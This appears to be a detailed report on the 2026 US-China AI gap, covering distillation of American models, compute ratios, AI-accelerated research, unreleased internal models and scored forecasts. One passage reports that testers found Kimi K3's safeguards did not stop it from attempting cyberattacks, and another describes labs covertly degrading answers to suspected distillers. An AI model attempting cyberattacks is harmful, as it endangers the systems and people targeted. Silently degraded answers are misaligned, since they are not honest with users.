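This is only a hypothesis, and the evidence from biology is against it. Fable 5 refused most of the requests in GeneBench-Pro, an OpenAI test of judgment in computational biology, yet K3 did better than expected on the test and beat both GPT-5.5 and an Opus model.

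A fair test would compare K3 with an American model on equally difficult tasks, some that Claude refuses and some that it doesn't.

### Why copying doesn't produce a lead

Distillation trains a student model to match its teacher, so perfect imitation would only make it as good as the teacher. A lab can do slightly better by keeping only the teacher's best answers or by learning from several teachers. A student with Claude's coding and GPT's mathematics could in principle beat both overall. The agencies say that Chinese companies are trying to combine the best features of each American model, but no Chinese model has led the ECI.

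Using a teacher as a judge limits the student less, because recognising a good answer is often easier than writing one. A student could therefore become better than its judge at some tasks. But that takes many attempts and a strong base model, so the lab still needs compute. DeepSeek's R1 paper similarly concluded that distillation is economical, but that going beyond the existing frontier may still require better base models and larger-scale reinforcement learning.

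Copying also takes time. If a Chinese lab releases its model four months after the American one it learned from, and the frontier is rising by 14 ECI points a year, the frontier will have moved almost five points. Outside labs can't learn from models that American labs keep to themselves. thezvi expects that switching from following to leading would be difficult and expensive for China, and would take a while even if American labs stopped.

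### What happens if American labs cut off access

Anthropic responded to the February campaigns by improving detection, tightening checks on some kinds of accounts, and working to make Claude's answers less useful for training. It also began sharing technical information with other labs, cloud companies, and the authorities. The White House promised in April to help companies coordinate. In September, the security agencies recommended going further and subtly altering answers to suspected distillers, for example by making the reasoning shallower.

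Companies that give a suspected distiller worse answers wouldn't tell the account holder, according to SecureWorld, because a distiller who knew would look for a way around it. But a legitimate customer who sends many similar requests could also get worse answers without knowing it.

Congress has considered penalties for unauthorized distillation. The House Select Committee on the CCP wants the government to treat it as industrial espionage and to consider putting DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax on its list of restricted companies. By May, a House committee had unanimously approved a bill against distillation, according to Anthropic, which also asked Congress to make clear that the practice is illegal. That request suggests current law is uncertain, although the copying breaks the US companies' terms of service. CyberScoop's *Feds accuse China of 'systematic' distillation of U.S. AI models*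 notes that American AI companies also face lawsuits over the copyrighted work they trained on.

The lag formula gives an upper limit on the effect of a complete cutoff if we assume that *E* would fall to one, meaning Chinese labs would get no more from each chip than American labs do. The table starts from a seven-month lag at a ratio of 8 to 1, and its ranges cover effective compute growing 7.5-fold to 12-fold a year.

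| US compute ÷ Chinese compute | Lag if E stays the same (months) | Lag if E falls to 1 (months) |
|---|---|---|
| 8 (about the present ratio) | 7 to 9 | 10 to 12 |
| 16 (end of 2028, close to current policy) | 10 to 13 | 13 to 17 |
| 29 (end of 2028, no smuggled or rented chips) | 13 to 16 | 16 to 20 |

Losing the whole advantage of following and distilling US models adds three to four months to China's lag in each case. At today's compute ratio, the lag would then be at or below the 12-month threshold. If the ratio also doubled, the lag would probably exceed the threshold.

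A real cutoff would do less, because Chinese labs would still know which goals were reachable, read papers, hire people and study American products, and because *E* also includes the share of compute that each side spends on research. If distillation supplies half of the advantage on a logarithmic scale, losing it would add one and a half to two months to the gap. Chinese labs could also use each other's open-weight models as teachers, with access to their full output probabilities. That would help the weaker labs catch up with Moonshot, but Moonshot would get no help in catching up with Anthropic.

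Anthropic's *2028* suggests that cutting off China's illicit access to chips and models might secure an American lead of 12 to 24 months. The formula supports the lower part of that range, but it gives a lead of only 20 months even if China loses every smuggled and rented chip and all of *E*.

The company also argues that restricting chips would limit distillation, because large-scale copying requires compute. This holds for reinforcement learning with Claude as the judge, but imitation needs little compute. Training K3 once on 6.8 billion tokens would take about 0.04% of its estimated pretraining compute.

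So far there is little sign that the measures have slowed Chinese labs. In *U.S. Vows to Fight Distillation Attacks*, Uren (2026) doubted in May that Washington's plan would scare them. If the agencies are right that Moonshot took significant data from Fable 5, the defenses Anthropic had been building since February failed to protect a model only weeks old. Moonshot then released Kimi K3.1 Pro in October. Its large improvement came mostly from post-training, where losing access to US models should hurt first.

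It is too early to tell whether the crackdown on distillation works. In late November, Ahmed named it, alongside export controls, among the pressures on Chinese labs. But K3.1 Pro came out less than seven weeks after the September advisory, and Moonshot could have collected its training data before the advisory. Labs also keep whatever they have already copied. The first Chinese models trained mostly on data gathered since the advisory will probably come out in 2027.

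## Whether AI-assisted research and unreleased models widen the lead

The lag formula assumes that American and Chinese methods improve at the same rate, which may stop being true now that AI models do much of the work of improving those methods. A lab with better models and more chips could do research faster and build still better models, so its lead could grow even if the ratio of chips stayed the same. American labs also use new models internally for weeks or months before releasing them, so the lead may already be longer than public scores suggest.

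### How a lead could feed on itself

Davidson (2026), in *Updates from METR report*, breaks the feedback loop into three steps. More capable models supply more and better research labor. That labor speeds up research as a whole, if the lab has enough compute to test the ideas. Faster research then produces more capable models. Recursive self-improvement would mean that AI could design and build its own successor without human help. Anthropic has not reached that point, according to its *When AI builds itself*.

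Compute matters twice in this loop, because it runs both the AI researchers and their experiments. Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, uses a simple model by Ryan Greenblatt:

research speed ∝ labor^0.55 × compute for experiments^0.45

Suppose an American lab has ten times as much compute as a Chinese lab and the same number of researchers. If people do all the research, the extra chips only run experiments, and the American lab works 2.8 times as fast (10^0.45). If AI does all the research, the American lab can also run ten times as many AI researchers, so it works ten times as fast. Its lead in results would grow more slowly than that, because each improvement tends to be harder to find than the last.

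This means we can no longer assume that *a*, the yearly growth in the efficiency of methods, is the same on both sides. If American methods improve faster than Chinese ones, *E* falls every year and the lag keeps growing. Suppose the efficiency of American methods grows ninefold a year instead of threefold, while compute still grows fourfold a year on both sides. American progress would then be about 1.4 times as fast as before. The table starts from a lag of seven months.

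| Yearly improvement in Chinese methods | Lag after one year (months) | After two years | After three years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9-fold, the same as American methods | 4.9 | 4.9 | 4.9 |
| 5.2-fold | 6.7 | 8.5 | 10.4 |
| 3-fold, as before | 8.5 | 12.2 | 15.9 |

The effect of AI-assisted research on the gap depends on how unevenly the two countries benefit from it. If Chinese labs speed up as much as US labs, the lag shrinks to about five months, because both countries make the same progress in less time. If Chinese labs don't speed up at all, the lag takes almost two years to reach 12 months.

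### Signs that the loop has started

METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, measures the length of the tasks a model can complete half the time, based on how many hours a skilled person would need. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) found in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that this length doubles about every 3.6 months on mostly software tasks. It was about an hour in March 2025, and the best public models now reach up to 27 hours on tasks with checkable answers. A Chinese model seven months behind on that trend would manage about seven hours.

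The models did much worse when the work required judgment. METR asked them to design new AI evaluations, and its staff considered none of the results useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). Reinforcement learning is hard to apply to such work because nobody can quickly check whether a new research direction is good. For now, models seem much better at carrying out research than at deciding what to research.

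The most direct evidence that AI is speeding up AI development comes from METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). METR staff spent eleven weeks at the company, reviewing internal data and interviewing about fifteen employees. They concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) adds that METR would not be surprised if the speedup were closer to 1.3 or 3 times. On Anthropic's version of the ECI, the speedup was 1.9 times, with a 95% interval from 1.5 to 2.8. METR guesses that AI accounts for about 80% of the current acceleration.

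Cotra (2026), who works at METR but had no part in the assessment, estimates in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* that doubling overall progress would now take roughly ten times as much research labor. If training compute grows no faster than before, methods have to improve about two to three times as fast. If labor and experiments matter equally and the compute for experiments also grows no faster, research labor must rise by the square of that, or four to nine times. Cotra's estimate is higher because ideas also get harder to find. Anthropic's staff informally report a twelvefold increase from their internal models, which is close to that estimate, though people can easily misjudge how much a tool helps them.

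Outsiders can't check most of METR's reasoning, because Anthropic redacted the majority of the evidence that METR found most informative. Anthropic was removing details that "could accelerate other AI developers", an understandable precaution for a lab whose competitors are close behind. Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, notes that the estimated speedup ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 depending on how METR analyses the benchmarks. Including other developers' models lowers the estimate to 1.4, about the rate assumed in the table above.

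Anthropic's own figures also suggest a large speedup. In August, the public version of an Anthropic document said that AI was making the company's research faster, "but not yet by a factor of 2". *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that the private version gave a central estimate just below two and called a higher figure plausible. Fortune (2026) reports that Claude writes more than 80% of the code added to Anthropic's codebase, and that engineers ship about eight times as much code per quarter as before 2025. The code figures are weak evidence of research speed by themselves, since eight times as much code has come with only about twice the progress.

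METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026) reports a small experiment on how much a newer model helps researchers. Participants had eight hours to make a training script run faster, using either Fable 5 or Opus 4.6, a model about four months older. People using Fable 5 matched the other group's eight-hour result in about 4.4 hours, a 1.8-fold speedup. Under Greenblatt's formula, 1.8 times as much labor makes research about 1.4 times as fast. The pilot used a single, easily measured task, so the advantage may be much smaller in research that depends on judgment.

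The speedup that Epoch AI found in ECI scores began in April 2024, before AI could do much research, so it isn't evidence of this loop. In a separate analysis, Epoch AI found a speedup on three metrics that mostly cover programming and mathematics, and cautioned that the speedup might not extend to tasks that are harder to check.

### Whether American labs have pulled ahead because of it

If AI-assisted research were already widening the gap, the best American ECI score should have risen faster than the best Chinese one since late 2025. The scores don't show that for the first half of 2026. The table lists each country's best score on the days DeepSeek-R1, Kimi K2.5 and Kimi K3 came out.

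| Period | American gain (ECI points per year) | Chinese gain (ECI points per year) |
|---|---|---|
| January 2025 to January 2026 | 12 | 8 |
| January to July 2026 | 16 | 20 |

AI progress sped up in both countries, and more in China, partly because of K3's size. But METR dates Anthropic's acceleration to about October 2025, and after at least nine months it had not visibly widened the gap.

The autumn, when the frontier rose at twice its usual pace, fits the feedback argument better. More compute could also have produced some of those gains. But Lorica reports that METR is confident faster growth in training compute doesn't explain Anthropic's acceleration, which makes AI assistance a more likely cause there.

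Even so, not all American companies share the advantage. Google, Meta and xAI had plenty of chips and access to AI coding tools, yet all three trailed K3 in July. The data are consistent with two companies starting to pull away from everyone else, including their American rivals, but a few months of unusually strong releases are too little evidence to show that AI-assisted research is the reason.

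Much of the evidence for acceleration also comes from models that outsiders can't use. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, Mowshowitz (2026) concedes that someone looking only at public models could see one jump at Mythos and otherwise no change in the rate of progress, but thinks the unreleased models rule this out. Including the newest ones raises the estimated speedup from about 1.7 to about 1.9. This isn't direct evidence about the gap with China, because nobody has comparable data on Chinese labs' in-house models.

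### What could keep the lead from growing

Experiments may limit research more than ideas do. Under Greenblatt's formula, a lab with a fixed amount of compute for experiments needs 3.5 times as much labor to double its research speed, and more than 12 times as much to quadruple it. That limit can easily cause a feedback loop to stall. Davidson thinks the twofold speedup at Anthropic rules out the strongest version of this objection, that extra labor makes little difference, but he finds it plausible that compute will become a bottleneck later.

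Tadepalli argues that compute was already responsible for much of the speedup. A lab has a strong reason to give its researchers more chips when they can test more ideas. If Anthropic increased its research compute in proportion, AI accounted for less than half of the acceleration, rather than METR's 80%. This doesn't contradict METR's conclusion about training compute, because labs run experiments on separate compute from the final training run.

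A compute bottleneck would make a runaway lead less likely, but it wouldn't help China much. Chinese labs are shorter of chips than of researchers, so they would hit that limit sooner. Davidson also says some improved methods might work only in very large training runs, which would favor the labs with the biggest clusters.

Chinese labs can automate research too. Any of them can run Kimi K3 on its own chips without an American company's permission. K3 matched Fable 5 at writing fast code for AI chips, a skill that helps a lot when a lab is short of compute. scaling01 explains that researchers have to test each new design in a series of experiments, and faster code reduces the compute those experiments need.

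AI's poor judgment may also hinder followers less than leaders. A leading lab has to decide which directions are worth exploring, and METR's results suggest that models help little with that. A follower already knows from the leader's products which goals are reachable, so it mainly needs help with engineering, where models are strong. This could partly offset the leader's advantage of having better models.

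If AI speeds up research equally everywhere, that also helps followers, because their lag in months shrinks. But labs would still have to wait for chips to arrive, and a training run of a given size would take just as long unless the lab added chips or found a more efficient method.

### What public releases hide

Anthropic's Mythos Preview shows how far ahead of public models an internal model can be. Anthropic's staff had a version of it by February 24, 2026, six weeks before the company announced it on April 7 and gave access only to selected users. The best public American model that day in February scored 156.2 on the ECI, and the best Chinese one, Kimi K2.5, scored 148.2, a gap of 8 points. If the internal version was already as capable as Mythos Preview's estimated score of 161 implies, the American lead was about 13 points.

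The difference of almost five points equals about four months of normal progress. In July, scaling01 calculated that Anthropic's scores were rising by 25 points a year with Mythos Preview included and 18 without it.

The US government restricted access further in June. Woodward and Rogoyski (2026) recount in *Sovereign by necessity?* that the Commerce Department required Anthropic to get a license before providing its two most advanced models to any foreign person, including foreign nationals living in the United States. Officials were reportedly worried about the models' hacking ability. Anthropic couldn't quickly separate foreign users from American ones, so it disabled its Mythos and Fable models for everyone. The more widely used Fable 5 returned on July 1.

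Delaying a model's first release changes the measured backward-looking lag, but switching the model off later doesn't, because the lag depends on when the model first came out. If Kimi K3.1 Pro scores 160, the first public American model to beat it was GPT-5.5 Pro in April, which gives a lag of 7.4 months on December 5. Counting from February 24, when Anthropic's staff had Mythos Preview, gives 9.3 months. A fair comparison would also count K3.1 Pro from the day Moonshot's staff could use it, so the true correction is probably less than two months.

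Withholding a model also leaves followers with less to learn from. If a Chinese lab takes seven months to match an American model once it can study it, the lag is seven months when the American company releases the model immediately. If the company first uses the model internally for three and a half months, roughly the time between February 24 and Fable 5's release, the real lag is ten and a half months, though public scores would still show seven.

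That example exaggerates the effect, because Chinese labs don't depend entirely on studying American models. They could also study GPT-5.5 Pro, which OpenAI released only 16 days after Anthropic announced Mythos Preview and which scored about as well. One company can't keep a capability from followers for long if a rival is selling it, so withholding works much better when all the leading companies do it or the government makes them.

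Moonshot has been accused of distilling Fable 5 to build K3. The June shutdown made Fable 5 unavailable for part of the 37 days between the two models' releases, so Moonshot had fewer than 37 days to learn from it.

scaling01 argued in July that OpenAI and Anthropic were holding back their best models because of legal uncertainty over dangerous capabilities, and presumed that GPT-6 had already finished training. OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra seven weeks later, after extra safety testing, which fits that guess. The companies can't hold models back indefinitely, however, because they need customers to pay for their chips.

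### Whether Chinese labs hold models back too

No Chinese lab is publicly known to have used a model for months while keeping it from ordinary customers, as happened with Mythos Preview. This is weak evidence that none has, since a lab that kept such a model secret would leave few traces.

Moonshot's behavior suggests that it releases models with little delay. It offered K3 on the day it announced the model and scheduled the weights for release within eleven days. Woodward and Rogoyski report that the British and American testers found K3's safeguards didn't stop it from attempting cyberattacks, so Moonshot evidently didn't wait to solve that problem. Chinese labs also have commercial reasons to release quickly. Several of them compete for the national record, and an impressive model may look ordinary within two months.

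If American labs typically wait one to three months longer than Chinese labs to release models, the real lag is longer than the public one by about that much. Adding this to the public estimate of three to seven and a half months gives a lag of roughly four to ten and a half months. The upper end would be close to a year, though still short of a wide gap.

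## What forecasters predicted and how they have fared

People have been predicting a wider or narrower gap since at least 2024, and some of their predictions are now old enough to score. Most forecasters didn't say how they would measure the gap, so their scores below use the backward-looking lag on the ECI, with other tests as a check.

### Predictions about the lead

Xu (2024) made the earliest of these predictions in *The US-China AI Gap Widens in 2026*, an essay published in October 2024, three months before DeepSeek released R1.

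Whether Xu was right depends on whether the gap is measured in months or ECI points. On December 1, 2025, the best Chinese model was 7.5 months and 6.6 points behind. A year later the lag is 3 to 7.5 months, so it has not grown. But the gap in points has, because Fable 5.2 scores 174, eight points above even the highest estimate given earlier for Kimi K3.1 Pro (166). Xu also predicted in the subtitle that Nvidia's Blackwell chips would move the "chip war" to the "cloud war". That has held up well, since Washington's main new restriction in November 2026 was on renting chips through foreign data centres.

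In a spring 2025 commentary for RAND, Lennart Heim expected China to match American models within the year. That did not happen on the ECI, although Alibaba came close in July 2025. But Heim also thought that export controls "may eventually bite harder" as training clusters grew. He gave no date for this second prediction, so no outcome could refute it.

*Global Compute and National Security* (Egan 2025), written for the Washington think tank CNAS, said the gap "should widen" if technical trends held and export controls increasingly hindered China. It argued that the country with the most compute can train bigger models, run more of them and try more experiments, and that these advantages reinforce each other. Measured in months, the gap did not widen in the first year. Kimi K2 was 6.8 months behind when it came out in July 2025, and Kimi K3 was 4.4 months behind the following July.

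But Egan's condition about export controls didn't hold that year either. The US government let Nvidia resume H20 sales to China the month CNAS published the report, and approved H200 sales in December. The prediction is too vague to call wrong. It also supports the report's recommendation of stronger controls. Open Philanthropy, a foundation that funds a lot of research on AI risk, helped pay for the report, though CNAS says it keeps full editorial control.

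Other measures also showed the US lead shrinking until autumn 2026. Fortune (2026) reported that the lead on Arena fell from more than 300 points in May 2023 to 39 in March 2026. In August, Semafor's *China closes the gap in AI race with US* (2026) reported a similar finding from Bloomberg.

In *Why AI Safety Won't Make America Lose The Race With China*, a late 2025 post on Astral Codex Ten, Scott Alexander equates a tenfold advantage in compute with a lead of one to two years. He thinks China's strategy is to accept a lag of about that length while it catches up on chips. The actual lag at the time was seven to nine months, so his estimate was too high.

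The AI Futures Project made the most successful prediction so far. It expected China to stay three to six months behind the US through 2028, as happens in AI 2027, the scenario it published in April 2025. From that month until Kimi K3's release in July 2026, the ECI lag was within the predicted range about half the time and above it the rest of the time.

The group's *Why America Wins* defends the forecast against readers who thought it underestimated China. It starts from an estimate that the United States had five times as much advanced compute as China, and argues that this ratio should hold. Chinese companies were spending about a quarter as much as American companies on AI chips, and each unit of compute cost them around 60% more because of export controls. These figures imply that American companies were adding about 6.4 times as much compute (4 × 1.6), not far from the existing ratio.

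Some readers thought Chinese talent would make up for this. The group replied that research secrets leak in both directions and that researchers need compute to test their ideas. In its model, a thousand times as many top researchers make progress only 25 times as fast, so it concluded that a two- to fourfold Chinese advantage in talent would hardly matter. That seems too dismissive, because the advantage would make research 1.4 to 1.9 times as fast if the same power law applies to small increases.

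The group was right, but partly for the wrong reasons. China stayed nearly as close as the group predicted, without the national project that the forecast had assumed and even though later estimates put the compute ratio at eight or ten to one.

These forecasters did not work independently. Egan thanks Heim and Romeo Dean, one of AI 2027's authors, for comments on drafts, and Alexander helped write AI 2027. Their agreement that compute will largely decide the race is therefore weaker evidence than agreement among four independent forecasters would be.

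### Anthropic's two scenarios for 2028

In May 2026, Anthropic described two scenarios for 2028 that differ mainly in American policy. In one, Washington stops chip smuggling, closes off foreign data centres and disrupts distillation. American models are 12 to 24 months ahead in that scenario, with a growing lead. If an American lab makes a leap in 2028 comparable to Mythos Preview, China has nothing similar until 2029 or 2030.

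In the other scenario, Washington leaves the loopholes open or loosens the rules. Chinese models are only a few months behind, and China gains an advantage by adopting them faster in its economy and armed forces. Huawei and Alibaba also sell cheap computing worldwide, running models that are good enough for most customers. Anthropic's introduction describes China "even overtaking America", but that doesn't happen in the scenario itself.

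It is too early to score either one. Because the forecast is conditional, a seven-month lag in 2028 wouldn't refute it unless Washington had also tightened its policies. The forecast would clearly fail if the lead were short despite strict enforcement, or long despite lax enforcement. Since May, rental licenses and the crackdown on distillation have moved policy towards the first scenario, but much depends on enforcement.

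Anthropic would profit from the policies it recommends. It wants Washington to restrict its Chinese rivals' access to chips, stop them from copying Claude and promote American AI abroad, so it has a reason to make the benefits of tighter policy sound large. The forecast may still be right, and the lag formula supports the lower part of its range.

Anthropic wrote that Chinese labs seemed to be moving away from open source and keeping their best models to themselves. That claim has held up poorly, because Moonshot has since published the weights of K3.1 Pro, the strongest Chinese model on the Artificial Analysis index, according to EconoTimes.

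### When would China match Fable 5?

The most precise predictions of when China would catch up came from an exchange on X in June 2026, just after Zhipu released GLM-5.2. According to 财联社's *中国大模型何时能达Fable级别？* (2026) ("When will Chinese models reach Fable's level?"), a user asked Teortaxes, a pseudonymous independent researcher, how long China would need to match Claude Fable 5. Teortaxes answered seven months, with a window of November to December 2026. Seven months from June is January, so the window makes more sense if the count starts with Mythos Preview's announcement in April.

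Elon Musk replied that it would probably be the first quarter of 2027. He added that catching up on benchmarks is fairly easy, but that matching Fable 5 in "true usefulness" by then would be impressive. Musk's company SpaceXAI competes with both countries' labs and rents compute to Anthropic.

Zhipu's founder, Tang Jie, replied to Musk that it "won't take that long". Shen (2026), in *China to match Anthropic’s top AI model in 2026*, interpreted this as a promise for 2026, but Tang gave no date. He was also promoting a model his company had released that week.

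All three left open what it means to match Fable 5. By one standard, it took a week. Udinmwen (2026), in *Template-driven GLM-5.2 design system wins through stable frontend patterns*, reported on June 25 that GLM-5.2 had passed Fable 5 on a leaderboard for web design. Broader and harder tests give different answers:

| Test | Fable 5 | Best Chinese result | Has China matched it? |
|---|---|---|---|
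| Arena, front-end coding | 1,631 | 1,679 (Kimi K3) | Yes, in July |
| Artificial Analysis index, after the September change of tests | 50 | 55 (Kimi K3.1 Pro) | Yes, in October |
| Artificial Analysis, private office work | 1,574 | 1,543 (Kimi K3) | Nearly |
| Surge AI, long finance tasks | 18.3% | 17% (Kimi K3.1 Pro) | Nearly |
| ECI | 162.5 | 157.3 (Kimi K3) | Not by mid-August |

K3.1 Pro's score of 55 on the Artificial Analysis index comes from the company that runs the index, and Franzen reports the same figure. That makes it more reliable than the 46 to 47 reported by EconoTimes, which would put the model below Fable 5.

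K3.1 Pro's gains over K3 were very uneven. Franzen reports that its score on Terminal-Bench 4.0, a test of command-line work, rose from 13% to 67%. Terminal-Bench is one of ten tests in Artificial Analysis's index. If the tests were weighted equally, it would account for about half of K3.1 Pro's 11-point gain on the index. K3.1 Pro improved only from 47% to 52% on Humanity's Last Exam, a set of expert-level questions, and from 23% to 25% on a physics test. In Moonshot's own comparison, it scored 38% on scientific computing tasks, while GPT-6 Astra scored 68%.

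Chinese models had probably matched Fable 5 in everyday coding and office work by October. There is much less reason to think they had matched it in science or mathematics, and they were still far behind on FrontierMath's hardest tier.

Musk's stricter standard is harder to apply. The closest test may be GDPval-AA, which covers real-world work tasks. In July, Artificial Analysis rated Fable 5 at 1,760, 92 points above K3. K3.1 Pro later scored 312 points higher than K3 on a revised version of the test, so it is very likely ahead of Fable 5 there. On that evidence, Musk's forecast was a few months too cautious.

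Zhipu has not caught up. GLM-5.3 scored 44 on the revised Artificial Analysis index, according to The Code, a newsletter that reproduced the company's results. *US Chip Curbs Are Stalling China's Next AI Models* (Faisal, 2026) cites a Reuters report that Zhipu planned to release GLM-5.5, a model with about 3 trillion parameters, in November. Zhipu then moved its target to the end of the year, and the launch could slip into 2027.

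### Trend lines

After Kimi K3's release, scaling01 extended the Chinese and American trends on two indexes. On the Artificial Analysis index, Moonshot would overtake Anthropic in February 2027 and China would overtake the United States late that year, but on the ECI, China would never overtake the United States.

The Artificial Analysis forecast is not going well. The best Chinese model was three points behind in July, nine in September, three again in October and ten in November. The tests changed in September, which explains some of that movement and means that a forecast based on the old version can't be scored strictly.

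The national ECI trend line reaches 161, Mythos Preview's estimated score, in March 2027. scaling01 also fitted lines for individual companies. Moonshot's line reaches 161 on December 23, 2026, and Zhipu's on December 31. K3.1 Pro would have reached it before all three dates if it scored at least 3.7 points more than K3. That is possible, but Moonshot's earlier intermediate releases each gained only two or three points.

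Forecasters did better over short periods. When K3 came out, scaling01 guessed that it would score 156 to 157 on the ECI, scaling01's readers guessed 158 to 159, and Teortaxes guessed 157 to 158. Epoch AI later scored K3 at 157.3, within Teortaxes's range and less than a point from the other two. The forecasters already had other benchmark results for K3 when they guessed, so this was much easier than predicting how a model that didn't exist yet would perform.

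### The scores

| Forecaster | Made | Prediction | Due | Result by December 5, 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Xu | October 2024 | The gap widens | 2026 | Right in points, wrong in months |
| Heim | Spring 2025 | China matches US models | End of 2025 | Wrong |
| Heim | Spring 2025 | Export controls may bite harder | No date | Too vague |
| AI Futures Project | Spring 2025 | China is 3 to 6 months behind | Through 2028 | Slightly too short so far |
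| Egan | July 2025 | The gap should widen, if controls increasingly hinder China | No date | Too vague |
| Alexander | Late 2025 | A tenfold compute lead is worth 1 to 2 years | No date | Too long so far |
| Anthropic | May 2026 | A 12- to 24-month US lead is possible if policy tightens | 2028 | Too early |
| Teortaxes | June 2026 | China matches Fable 5 | November to December 2026 | About right on Artificial Analysis, undecided on the ECI |
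| Tang | June 2026 | China matches Fable 5 before Musk expects | Before the first quarter of 2027 | Right on Artificial Analysis, undecided on the ECI |
| Musk | June 2026 | China matches Fable 5, probably | First quarter of 2027 | Too late on Artificial Analysis, undecided on the ECI |
| scaling01 | July 2026 | China leads on Artificial Analysis if trends continue | Late 2027 | Too early, but off course |
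| scaling01 | July 2026 | China's ECI trend reaches 161 | March 2027 | Too early |

### Why the forecasts missed

Some forecasters undercounted China's chips. Alexander wrote that Chinese labs mainly used stockpiled and smuggled American chips, but omitted the ones they rent abroad. ChinaTalk estimates that rented chips make up more than a third of China's compute. Leaving them out makes the American advantage look about 1.6 times as large as it is, which adds roughly two months to the predicted lag. The rented chips were also unusually useful. KIberblick's *GLM-5.5 und Kimi K4 kommen wohl später* (2026) ("GLM-5.5 and Kimi K4 will probably come later") cites a report in The Information that Nvidia chips abroad were crucial to developing Kimi K3.

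Alexander also gave too little weight to the fact that a follower needs less compute than a leader to reach the same capability. He argued that Chinese models were no more efficient than American ones, which may well be true of their methods, but a follower has this advantage even when its methods are no better. Without an adjustment for it, the lag formula gives about 11 months for a tenfold compute advantage, close to the low end of Alexander's range.

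Egan acknowledged that following an established path is much easier and cheaper. Her report still predicted a wider gap because it expected American advantages to reinforce each other. The first clear signs of this in the ECI appeared only in the autumn of 2026.

Predictions that China would catch up often came just after an impressive Chinese release, when the lag is shortest. Three months after R1's release, Heim predicted parity. The exchange about Fable 5 began within days of GLM-5.2's release, and Teortaxes based his estimate on GLM-5.2 being about as good as Claude Opus 4.7 or 4.8. GLM-5.2 scored almost six points below Opus 4.8 on the ECI. His forecast still did well because another company, Moonshot, improved faster than Zhipu, the developer of GLM-5.2.

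scaling01 fitted trend lines at an equally flattering moment. In mid-July, Artificial Analysis counted six labs with scores above 50 on its index, up from two in early June. scaling01 warned that K3 might be an outlier, and suspected that American labs were holding back better models. The American releases of the autumn supported that suspicion.

Policy has been the hardest thing to predict, because Washington has both loosened and tightened its rules within months. According to Anthropic, the House voted 369 to 22 in January 2026 to restrict remote access to chips, but the bill had not passed the Senate by May. A forecaster could reasonably have expected chip rentals to continue, but the Commerce Department restricted them by regulation in November.

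That change could invalidate forecasts based on Moonshot's recent pace. KIberblick reports that the company's interval between flagship models could grow from six months to twelve or more if it loses all access to foreign compute, which would delay Kimi K4 until mid-2027. *Moonshot reportedly turns to Google and Meta models for distillation* (Constantin, 2026) also reports that OpenAI and Anthropic have been cutting off Moonshot's access to their models, so it has begun distilling Google's and Meta's, which are generally weaker.

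These reports rely on unnamed insiders, and the new rule can't explain every delay. Zhipu had planned to release GLM-5.5 in November, the month the rule took effect, so it was probably behind schedule before it lost any compute.
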